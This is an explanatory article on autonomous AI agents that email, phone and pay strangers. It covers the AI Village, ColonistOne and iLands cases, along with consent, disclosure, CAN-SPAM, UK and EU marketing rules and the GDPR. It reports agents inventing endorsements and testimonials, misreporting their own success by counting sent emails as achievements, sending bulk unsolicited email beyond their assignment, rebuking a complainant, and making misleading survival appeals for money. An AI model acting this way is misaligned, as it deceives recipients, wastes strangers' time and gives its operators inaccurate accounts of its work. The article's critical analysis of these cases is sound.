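# AI agents that contact people and pay for information on their own: consent, impersonation and liability

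## How an AI agent comes to write, call and pay on its own

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account, a phone line or a payment account. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. A chatbot shows that text to its user and waits, while an agent sends it directly to another program, which acts on it. According to the blog AI Weirdness, the action can be anything from reading a file to buying a sofa with the user's credit card.

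Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, offered a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used products, used a stricter definition. To be included, a system had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, handle vague requests, and take consequential decisions with little human oversight.

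By late 2026 consumers could buy agents that write, call and pay. Meta's personal agent Muse sends emails and books travel through the apps its user connects, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. It also phones businesses in the United States for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month, as Keverenge reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026). OpenAI sells "dots", assistants that keep working in the background of ChatGPT. They connect to a user's email and check out in online shops, and each will soon have its own email address, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

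### The loop

LlamaIndex's *Agent Loop*, a tutorial for programmers, reduces an agent to a few lines of code. In words, the program does the following:

1. It passes the goal to the model, together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies what the tool needs (for an email: an address, a subject and a message).
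3. If the model has returned a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to a running record of the task.
4. The program sends the whole record back to the model, which produces the next tool call or the answer.
5. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

Many agents also have the model write a plan at the start and revise it as results come in. When the model calls a tool, the tool runs without any person involved. If someone is to confirm an action first, the developer has to add an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person confirms.

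### One request, from a search to a purchase

Suppose someone asks an agent to "find out what this clinic charges". The model drafts a plan that begins with a web search. The search needs none of the person's credentials; at most it uses the agent company's key to a search service. A person could watch the search on the screen and stop it, but would have little reason to. The clinic's website lists treatments but no prices. That result goes into the record, and the model next writes an email to the clinic.

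To send the email, the agent needs access to a mailbox. The user probably granted that access weeks earlier when connecting the account, so the message reaches the clinic under the user's own name. An agent with its own address would write from that address instead. A person could read the draft first and decide whether to send it. If the clinic does not reply within a day or two, the agent treats the missing reply as a result and continues the loop.

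An agent can also make phone calls. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* describes the steps Muse follows: it identifies the business, finds the number, selects the details to pass on, dials, works through the menu and stays on hold. The agent needs a phone line, either the user's number or one that the agent company supplies. The call may also disclose something more sensitive, such as a date of birth or the name of an insurer. A person could approve the call beforehand and remove details. Intervening is awkward once a receptionist has picked up, because she has to wait while the agent gets approval.

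The receptionist cannot quote a fee over the phone. Another search finds a company that sells a report on local clinic prices for $30, and the credential the agent now needs is a means of payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes one that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the wallet records what the user authorised. Other payment methods do not require this confirmation. With x402, a protocol named after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", software pays for a single web request by itself.

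The agent buys the report, finds the price in it and returns that price, which ends the loop. The original request was six words long and didn't mention an email, a call or a purchase. The agent took each step because the previous one had failed, and the loop runs until the model returns an answer. Whether the request permitted the agent to spend $30 is a question about its authority, meaning what the person who started it has permitted it to do, expressly or by implication. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that less human oversight leaves agents more room to misread what their users intended. An agent could ask before every doubtful step, but Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, point out that asking too often destroys the convenience people use agents for, while asking too rarely leads to serious mistakes.

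### The operator, the developer, the recipient and the seller

The person who typed the request is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its goal, accounts and money. An operator can be a private user of a personal agent or a company that runs hundreds of agents.

The developer is the company that makes the underlying model or the agent product, and these are often different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, regardless of who sells the product. Responsibility is even less clear when a business builds its own agent on another company's platform because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, neither company fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it. Developers also have their own interests, which Gabriel and colleagues note may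 not match the user's.

The receptionist is a recipient, someone an agent contacts who did not ask to be contacted. The company with the price report is a seller, anyone who supplies material, data or records to an agent for money. The seller gets paid, but the recipient typically has no contract with the operator or the developer and gives up time for a task that may bring her nothing.

### Approval, advance limits and the log

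How much an agent writes, calls and pays without a person's involvement depends less on its ability than one might expect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make separately from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before each action. The paper's scale has five levels, but three arrangements matter most for emails, calls and payments.

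**A person approves each action.** The agent drafts the email or fills the shopping basket, then waits for approval. ChatGPT Wallet handles purchases this way. This gives the operator the most control but requires the most attention. Attention fades, and Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", where users who have stopped reading approve things they never meant to allow. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects approval of every purchase to disappear, arguing that an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button.

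**A person sets limits in advance.** The operator states what the agent may do alone and what it must bring back for confirmation. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a simple version in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code may read files but must ask before it changes anything, and users can give it standing permission for routine tasks. For payments, The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases ahead of time within a spending limit, a category or a period. A mandate records such limits in a checkable instruction that states what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what price. These limits are weakest in situations the operator did not foresee. A $50 limit would have let the agent buy the clinic report, even if the operator did not think a price list was worth $30. Feng and colleagues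 add that an agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may not reliably recognise them.

**The agent acts, and the operator can read the log afterwards.** At the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Existing products come close to this. Staufer and colleagues describe six business platforms on which an incoming email or a database change can start an agent that then works without human involvement. They found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. For four others they found none, even though those agents run autonomously.

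Sources differ on how far agents act "on their own". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues place browser agents on the top two levels of the scale. The two claims conflict less than they seem to. An agent can be unreliable and depend on a person for its goal and accounts, yet still send an email that nobody has read beforehand, and only this last point matters to the recipient.

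Most products mix the arrangements. Some browser agents in the index ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, where the operator could lose something. An unwanted phone call does the operator almost no harm, so designers who focus on the operator's risks have little reason to make the agent stop before calling. Feng and colleagues likewise define five roles for the user but none for the person being called.

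### What separates a phone call from a web search

An agent that reads a web page uses what its publisher has already made available to visitors, without taking up anyone's working time. An email or a call takes a person's time, a purchase takes money, and a booking or an accepted offer can commit the operator to a contract. AI Weirdness distinguishes between agents inside and outside a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can only damage things its operator can accept losing. An agent that can write to real people is outside the sandbox.

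Such actions are also hard to reverse. Apologising in a second email does not give the recipient back the time spent reading the first, and personal details cannot be taken back once a receptionist has heard them. Payments are somewhat easier to reverse, because card protections cover eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. These protections are poorly suited to cases where the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered but the agent ordered the wrong thing. Wagman imagines a family holiday on which every booking is authorised and fulfilled, but the flights are for the wrong weekend.

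Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public programming interface. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, were irreversible. This is reassuring about agents in general but is weak evidence about agents whose job is to make enquiries, because messages to outsiders are most of their work. Programming dominated the sample, and the study appeared in February 2026, months before Muse and dots reached the public.

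### Four kinds of consent

The operator can consent to the use of their own mailbox, phone line and card, but only the recipient can consent for herself, and she may have four separate things to agree to.

- **To be contacted.** A clinic that prints its number invites calls from patients. Whether the invitation extends to software that calls for a patient is debatable, and it plainly does not extend to the receptionist's private mobile. Some products reflect the difference. Muse calls businesses, while Grok Bot, according to Keverenge, calls individuals who have consented.
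- **To be recorded.** A phone agent has to process the receptionist's speech in order to respond, and the product may then keep the audio or a transcript. Someone who agrees to talk has not thereby agreed to that.
- **To take part in research.** If the operator is comparing how 50 clinics answer the same question, the receptionist has become a participant in a study. She agreed to serve a customer, and she cannot agree to a study that nobody has told her about.
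- **To have one's data used.** The operator may store her answers, publish them under her name, sell them or train a model on them. A person can gladly give an interview and still refuse all of these.

A recipient can give any one of these and withhold the rest.

### Disclosure and false identities

The value of a recipient's consent depends on what she knows about the caller. Disclosure means telling her both that the sender or caller is an AI system and whom it acts for, so "I'm an AI assistant" is incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and the business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. The figure describes documentation as of the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the products, so some of the 21 may well disclose in practice.

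An agent may fail to disclose that it is an AI just by not mentioning it. If an agent writes an email and sends it from its operator's mailbox, under the operator's name and with the operator's permission, every line can be accurate and the clinic that receives it can still wrongly believe that the operator wrote it.

An invented identity presents the agent as a person or organisation that does not exist, such as "Laura" from a fictitious market research firm. Impersonation falsely presents the agent as a real person or organisation. Gabriel and colleagues warn that agents can do this with cloned voices and fake video as well as by email, which makes the deception harder to detect.

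Pretexting is using a false story or identity to obtain information about someone. An agent is pretexting if it tries to learn the date of a patient's next appointment by falsely claiming to call on behalf of the patient's sister. Telling the same story to get the clinic's price list would still deceive the receptionist, but it would not be pretexting, because a price list is not information about a person.

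## AI Village: unsolicited emails to charities, journalists and programmers

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat, pursue a common goal on the open internet and have their activity published. Sage, an American non-profit, has run it since April 2025. Sage is therefore the operator of every agent, and the developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies whose models it uses. In late 2025 the agents twice wrote to large numbers of strangers. They first promoted software they had built, mostly with false claims, and later sent thank-you notes, one of which caused a public row.

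### How Sage runs the Village

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes each agent as a single model with its own Linux computer, GitHub account and Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. The agent looks at a screenshot, then clicks, types or runs a command. After about 40 actions, it writes notes on what to keep and starts a new session with them, so a mistake in the notes can persist long after the session in which it was made.

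Sage sets a goal by posting a message in the chat, usually on a Monday, and then posts perhaps one to four more messages during the week. It intervenes little because it wants to see what agents do when nobody steers them. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 16 goals and 19 models between April and December. Viewers could also write to the agents at first, but Sage closed the chat to them before either email campaign began. The Village has kept growing, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents running eight hours a day.

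### October and November 2025: promotion by invented endorsement

On 20 October Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that checks which state benefits a person may qualify for, and planned to advertise it on Reddit. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a page on the Village's own website, reports that Reddit blocked the agents' network, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the others to email charities instead, and by the end of 28 October they had contacted more than 50 organisations. Nobody at Sage had asked for emails. As with the clinic's prices, the agents turned to a more intrusive method because the previous one had failed.

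The next goal, set on 3 November, was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents copied the format of Connections, a *New York Times* word game, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that they also wrote to health organisations and schools.

Sage published its own count in November, in Tekofsky's post *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. According to the post, four Claude agents (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or invented claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The post gives no exact figure for the errors or the deliveries. An earlier version stated that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, and accounts that rely on that version overstate how many people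 the agents reached.

The agents' own tallies are much more favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's page on the puzzle game, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The page counts all 60 emails to health organisations as delivered because none bounced, but that is poor evidence that a person received them. Sage's count deserves more weight because its staff could inspect the mailboxes.

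The false claims began after two representatives of Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, separately turned down the benefits tool. No other organisation replied about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the refusal it had received as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The agents exaggerated the claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, although another agent had run the test, and in another email credited the testing to a senior director at Heifer. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had received the other refusal and understood it correctly, eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

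The agents also invented endorsements for the puzzle game, which had no organisation like Heifer behind it. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the game nationwide. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers started lessons with it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. According to AI Digest, the game's final analytics showed 25 visitors.

It is harder to say whether any of this was lying. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning text. Opus 4.1's notes contained the refusal alongside the claim of social proof. Tekofsky also reports that a later search of 109,000 reasoning summaries from across the Village found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so. Whether the agents meant to deceive would have mattered little to a charity deciding whether to recommend the tool to poor families,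 because the endorsement was false either way. Heifer also had reason to object, because the agents used its name to promote something it had declined.

GPT-5 sent seven emails and showed the same pattern as the Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, but it may have stopped too early to show the pattern, because false claims in the puzzle campaign usually began only after five to ten messages.

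### December 2025: the email to Rob Pike

On 22 December Sage gave ten agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness during the holiday week. In the opening message, which appears in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage asked them to do as many as possible for a variety of people and didn't mention email. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it.

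That condition should have slowed the agents down, because almost nobody replied. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but the only confirmed positive response had come from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who runs a chair-caning business. The agents were counting emails they had sent. Under a procedure they invented, "Law M", a message counted once Gmail displayed a confirmation and the Sent folder had grown by one. They hardly checked whether anyone wanted the emails. The page, also written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts the total in the hundreds.

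One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the sequence of events from the logs that the Village's website loads in a visitor's browser. All times are UTC on 25 December.

1. At 18:37 Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address. Programmers who publish code on GitHub leave an email address attached to each change, and adding ".patch" to a change's web address displays it. The agent typed the address into Gmail, and its session ended.
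2. At 18:39 it reported that it had added a subject line in a new session, which also ended before it could write the message.
3. At 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career but had not sent them.
4. At 18:43 it reported clicking Send and watching the Sent folder go from 58 messages to 59. It declared "Act #3" complete and began looking for a fourth recipient, with Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, among the candidates.

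Earlier that morning the agent had written to two other designers of programming languages, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. No person approved the email to Pike, and the log entries that Willison published cover addresses, buttons and folders but not whether Pike would welcome it.

The email named Claude Opus 4.5 and the AI Village as the sender, and a notice at the bottom told Pike that he was dealing with an AI system whose conversations are public by default. This comes close to full disclosure, although the email named the project and not Sage, and it involved no impersonation or invented identity. Despite the disclosure, Pike responded with a furious, obscene post on the social network Bluesky.

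Two other recipients complained directly. Dan Abramov, a well-known programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness, and van Rossum wrote "Stop." AI Digest's page dates both complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, but that can't be right for van Rossum's, because the log in Willison's article shows that the agent did not email him until 18:28. The agent more likely read the complaints on 26 December, the day Sage introduced a rule against emailing anyone who had not written first. Sage extended the rule 37 minutes later to cover comments and code contributions on GitHub.

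### Whether a person should decide first

Willison's main objection was that agents were allowed to send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that the decision to take up a stranger's time should remain a human one. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he argued, and Sage's November post missed the point by concentrating on them.

The two episodes support this to different degrees. Anyone at Sage who had read the charity emails and knew of Heifer's refusals could have stopped them, and reading all 300 at two minutes each would have taken ten hours. The note to Pike is a harder case, because it was polite and correctly labelled, and a reviewer looking for errors might well have approved it. People also send plenty of spam, so a human decision isn't always a considerate one. But in December a person had decided only that the agents should be kind to strangers, and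 nobody had decided that they should email Pike. Review would have required someone to think about him as the recipient and made that person answerable for the choice.

Willison also criticised the email's signature, which emphasised the model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than the operator. Some people who saw it blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison on Twitter. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not yet worked out what to do about it. They had email accounts because Sage wanted to study real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the time wasted to be minimal. Sage had now added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt, the text each agent receives before it acts, and he conceded that it should have done so during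 the poverty goal.

The concession is the strongest part of the reply. Sage knew in November that its agents would write to strangers in bulk. Its post, as quoted by Willison, treated the agents' use of invented addresses as lucky protection. That protection was gone by December, when Claude Opus 4.5 could find a real address. An operator that relies on an agent's mistakes to protect outsiders has to expect the next model to make fewer of them.

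The claim about research value is stronger, because the Village produced evidence that a closed test might have missed, including how one misread refusal spread between agents. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, mocked Binksmith for calling such observation valuable and important. But researchers could have gathered most of that evidence without delivering the emails. If an agent has to submit each draft for approval, they still learn whom it would have contacted and what it would have claimed. They mainly lose the recipients' reactions, which they had no permission to collect.

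Sage later adopted nearly this arrangement. By mid-2026 an agent that wanted to contact someone new had to submit the recipient and the text, and Sage approved the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. This goes further than Willison's demand because it gives the reviewer a test to apply as well as a veto. Sage still enforces a denial only by prompting the agent not to proceed, which may not reliably stop it. Willison first thought the prompt was a poor substitute for disabling the email accounts, then realised that an agent with open internet access could register a new one elsewhere.

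### Whether a thank-you note does any harm

In a forum thread listed under benatkin, one commenter ridiculed the idea that a thank-you email had any real impact on people who had not consented to it, and said relatives had sent more meaningless emails. This is a fair point about individual emails. Pike lost perhaps a minute, not counting the time he spent angry, and the chair caner was apparently pleased.

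The comparison with relatives is weaker because a relative has a connection to the recipient and can write only so many letters, whereas the Village's agents worked through lists of famous programmers for days. The burden on each recipient stays small, but the total grows with the number of operators who try the same thing. Another commenter replied that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so the message was not really thanks. Someone who values a thank-you note for the trouble another person took to write it gets nothing from this one.

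The agent found Pike's address with the ".patch" method, which AI Digest notes works even when a programmer's profile hides the address. It is unclear whether Pike had hidden his, but an agent that uses this method will sometimes override a recipient's choice to keep an address private. The Village also publishes its agents' conversations by default, so a recipient who wrote back to object would be adding material to the experiment.

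Email industry standards do not settle the argument either. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two of them. Spamhaus, which maintains widely used blocklists, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, and the December campaign fits that definition. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, concentrates on bulk mail that uses deception to pass as personal mail. emailexpert argues that Law M amounted to "simulated engagement" under that guidance, but the agent was checking its own Sent folder and did not fake a response from anyone. Breaking either standard is not in itself against the law.

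### What the law on unsolicited email covers

The main American statute on unsolicited email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. It applies chiefly to commercial email, meaning messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. These messages must have an honest subject line, honest sender details, a postal address and a working way to opt out, and the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. The Act does not require prior consent, so a business may email a stranger repeatedly until the stranger opts out.

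The Act almost certainly did not cover the thank-you notes, because they advertised no commercial product. It is doubtful that it covered emails about the benefits tool, a non-profit's project for people in poverty, and it would probably not cover emails about a free puzzle game without advertising. In the summer of 2025, however, Village agents ran online shops and, as AI Digest records, competed to make the most profit. An email promoting the T-shirts from those shops would have been commercial. The Act would have applied to Sage even though software sent it, because the Act also covers whoever procures a message.

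Even then Pike could not have sued under the Act, because only the Federal Trade Commission, other public authorities and internet access providers can enforce it. The Act increases penalties for senders who generate addresses automatically or harvest them from websites that have promised not to share them, but only when the message is unlawful on other grounds.

Unlike the American Act, Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone uses email for direct marketing to an individual, with an exception for existing customers. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations contain a similar rule. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, also defines "marketing" more broadly than the American Act does. It includes messages that promote an organisation's aims and ideals, so a charity campaigning for support needs consent just as a shop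 does.

Under the UK rules, the emails about the benefits tool would therefore probably count as marketing even though nobody was selling anything. But most went to organisations, and the consent requirement protects individuals, sole traders and some partnerships, not companies. It would have protected a freelance games journalist but not a magazine's staff journalist using a company email account. The thank-you notes would probably not count as marketing under these rules either, because their content was praise for the recipient, though a strict regulator might consider their mention of the Village and link to its website promotional.

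These rules regulate a message's purpose and content. They don't address Willison's objection, that no person decided to send the message, and they don't cover an AI-written note that promotes nothing.

### Data protection when an agent collects an address

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies earlier, when someone collects the address. An email address that identifies a person is personal data even when it is on a public page, while a general address such as a charity's enquiries mailbox usually is not. The UK has kept its own version of the law with largely the same duties. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

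It is uncertain whether the GDPR applied to Sage. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, and outside organisations that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. An American non-profit that sends a thank-you note is not obviously doing either. If the GDPR does cover Sage or another operator, four of its duties matter here.

- **A legal basis.** Without consent, the operator would most likely rely on "legitimate interests". It must then have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the person's own interests do not outweigh that purpose. Research into agents is a genuine purpose, but needing Pike's address for it is harder to argue when volunteers could have received the emails.
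- **Notice.** Under Article 14, someone who obtains an address from elsewhere and uses it to write to its owner must explain, in the first message at the latest, who controls the data, why they hold it and where they got it. The notice in Pike's email covered none of these properly. It did not mention GitHub at all.
- **The right to object.** The first message must also draw attention to this right. For direct marketing an objection is final. In other cases where the operator relies on legitimate interests, it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and it is difficult to imagine compelling grounds for a second thank-you note to van Rossum.
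- **Accuracy.** The operator must take reasonable steps to keep personal data correct. The claim that a senior director at Heifer had tested the benefits tool was a false statement about an identifiable person, even if the email went to somebody else.

The operator has these duties because it decides why the data is needed. Sage set the goal and supplied the accounts, so it would be responsible for an address that Claude Opus 4.5 picked out on its own, and would have to justify publishing it. Willison redacted Pike's email address himself when he quoted the log. The Village's website had been sending that log to anyone who opened the page.

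The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so a private person who asked a personal agent to thank a favourite programmer would probably have none of these obligations, even though the programmer would receive the same email.

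## ColonistOne and iLands: agents that wrote to academics

Sage ran the AI Village to see what agents would do. The people behind the emails academics received in the summer of 2026 had more practical aims. One was a developer who wanted publicity for a website, and others used a commercial platform where agents can earn money towards their own running costs.

### ColonistOne: from a marketing task to 2,150 emails

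Jack Parnell is an AI engineer in Norfolk, England, who works on TheColony.ai, a social network for AI agents. In February 2026 he assigned an agent called ColonistOne to market the site. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, which interviewed Parnell and the agent, ColonistOne runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and has a GitHub account and an email address.

Some of what followed was recognisable marketing. ColonistOne introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum as the Chief Marketing Officer of The Colony, and a day later it announced three free tools that help other agents join. It also sent a story tip to Gergely Orosz, whose newsletter for software engineers has around 450,000 subscribers, and a bot at the newsletter permanently blocked ColonistOne's domain. *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach* describes that episode. The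 post appeared under the name Colin Easton, but its opening lines identify ColonistOne as the writer.

Between 1 June and 3 September the agent sent 2,150 emails. It told Hindustan Times that around 50 were story pitches to journalists and that almost all the others went to researchers. Each email to a researcher began with something that had gone wrong in the agent's own work, then asked whether the agent had reinvented a result from the researcher's field and, if not, what it should read.

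iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026), a reader's post on a Russian technology site, describes an email of this type. In August Achaz von Hardenberg, an ecologist at the University of Pavia, received a question about formulas he had developed for counting wild animals. The sender wanted to know whether they could also estimate hidden defects in computer code. The idea is sensible. If two observers walk the same forest and mostly record the same animals, they have probably missed few, and the same reasoning works for two reviewers looking for bugs. Software engineers have used it since the 1990s, though, so a literature search would have answered at least part of the question without von Hardenberg.

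The counts of emails and replies vary. Hindustan Times reports about 60 replies, while an earlier account gives about 2,000 recipients, at least 1,500 of them academics, and 45 exchanges. Most of the gap may come from counting different things. One person can receive two emails, a researcher at a company is not an academic, and a reply asking the agent not to write again may not count as an exchange. Neither set of figures is an audited count. The agent's mailbox would be better evidence than its answers, because it answers questions from memory notes it wrote for itself, and the detailed logs of its sessions disappear after 30 days.

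### What Parnell had authorised

Parnell told Hindustan Times that the mass emailing was "rather unexpected", but he let it continue because he wanted the agent to have creative autonomy. Whether ColonistOne had permission depends on its authority, and the law on people who act for others distinguishes several ways of giving authority. Software is not a person and cannot be an agent in that legal sense, but the distinctions still help to work out what an operator has agreed to.

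**Express permission** covers what the operator has said. Parnell told the agent to market the site and gave it the means to send email. In the interview, he mentions neither a rule limiting the email address to promotion nor an instruction to contact researchers.

**Implied permission** covers what a job ordinarily requires. Someone who hires a marketing manager need not tell her that she may write to journalists, so the story pitches are easily covered. The letters to researchers are harder to justify this way. One could argue that Parnell had left the method open and that a website for AI agents gains a reputation when its agent corresponds with professors. But when Hindustan Times asked ColonistOne whether it was a spam bot, it said in its defence that the letters sold nothing. If that is right, it is hard to see how they were marketing. If they did promote The Colony indirectly, they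 fall within the task, but the defence is weaker and the UK's broad rules on marketing email become relevant.

**Acceptance by conduct** settles most of the questions that implied permission leaves open. An operator who knows what the agent is doing, could stop it and lets it continue has accepted it, whatever the original instruction meant. Parnell knew about the emails while they were going out. According to the agent, its sessions begin only when he starts them, so he could have ended the correspondence by adding one line to its instructions or not starting the next session. What he accepted depends on what he knew, and it is unclear from the interview when he learned how many emails there were. ColonistOne mentions a cap of 50 emails a day but doesn't say who set it. If Parnell did, he had expressly approved bulk email.

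The permission has no clear end either. ColonistOne's notes contain no decision to stop after 3 September and no instruction from Parnell to do so. ColonistOne has not begun another round, but nothing in its account would prevent it from starting one.

A list of prohibitions does not solve this. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces a message from an agent whose operator had given it a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. Three rules barred it from borrowing the operator's identity, from forging documents or getting around identity checks, and from claiming to be human in certain circumstances. These are good rules against fraud, but none covers whether the agent may write to a stranger, so it could email Schneier without breaking any of them.

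Parnell's authorization, however clear, could not replace von Hardenberg's own consent. A recipient who never agreed to be contacted is in the same position whether or not the agent stayed within its instructions. The section on liability discusses whether exceeding those instructions changes who pays for harm.

One professor wrote to the operator, Parnell, about the agent's emailing. ColonistOne then emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy". The agent told Hindustan Times that it had not written again to people who said they didn't want its letters. That is consistent with its email to the professor if the professor never asked it to stop. Even so, it was a poor result for someone who had chosen to contact a person instead of the agent.

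### What an email costs each side

Running ColonistOne costs Parnell $80–100 a month, according to Hindustan Times. The table compares that cost with the recipients' time. Its figures are calculations that assume the agent's entire running cost went on email and every recipient spent two minutes on the message.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost for the period | 95 days, about 3.1 months, at $80–100 a month | $250–312 |
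| Running cost per email | $250–312 ÷ 2,150 | 12–15 cents |
| Recipients' time | 2,150 × 2 minutes | 72 hours |
| Emails per reply | 2,150 ÷ 60 | 36 |
| Running cost per reply | $250–312 ÷ 60 | $4–5 |
| Recipients' time per reply | 36 × 2 minutes | 72 minutes |

On these assumptions, the recipients bore the larger cost if their time was worth more than about $4 an hour. The first assumption overstates Parnell's share, because the agent also did other work. The second probably overstates the recipients' share, since many people delete such messages unread. If only a third of the recipients spent two minutes on the message, their total time falls to 24 hours and the break-even value rises to $10 to $13 an hour, which is still low for a professor. The table also omits the time that about 60 people spent writing back.

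Academics have long received cold letters, but the effort of writing them used to keep the number down. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 2,150 letters would need about 358 hours, or nine working weeks, and few people would do that to find out whether a result was original. An operator using an agent pays 15 cents a letter, and so needs little reason to send them.

### iLands: agents that run on tokens

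ColonistOne was one agent with one operator, whereas iLands, an American platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026, has tens of thousands of agents and tens of thousands of operators. *Nature* reported on 25 September that iLands agents had approached scientists, and Mint (2026) and several other outlets have summarised the article.

Users can create an iLands agent without programming skills by giving it a name, an avatar, a purpose and a personality. The agent runs on a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, according to Inc. Russia. It can keep records of what it has done and exchange notes with other agents. Running the model uses tokens, the platform's unit of payment, and an agent that runs out goes dormant. Its user can buy more tokens, or the agent can try to earn them by selling services.

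Mint reports more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, while iLands' home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, gives 77,508 for 23 October. "Active" includes agents in a low-power mode, so neither figure shows how many were sending email.

The agents rarely offered services that the recipients needed. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists a $20 fact-check, a description of what is visible on street-view maps, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. One agent offered journalists a story about how almost nobody was buying what AI agents were selling. An agent also offered to make a portrait of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, for $20, and wrote that the money would help it survive.

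That appeal is misleading because, under the platform's own rules, an agent without tokens is dormant and its user can wake it by paying. Inc. Russia reports that the founder, Kaixin Tang, says users buy about 80% of tokens, so most of the money that keeps these agents running comes from the people who created them. Walsh was being asked to pay in the user's place, and he could not tell from the offer whether the user was unable to pay or had just not bothered.

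### Adrian Barnett and the request for data

In August an iLands agent wrote to Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and asked for his data on potentially fraudulent research papers for a project of its own. The agent identified itself as an AI and promised not to pass the data on. Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he did not know where it would end up. newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, a Greek summary of the *Nature* article, adds that he could not tell who would have access to the data or who would benefit from the work.

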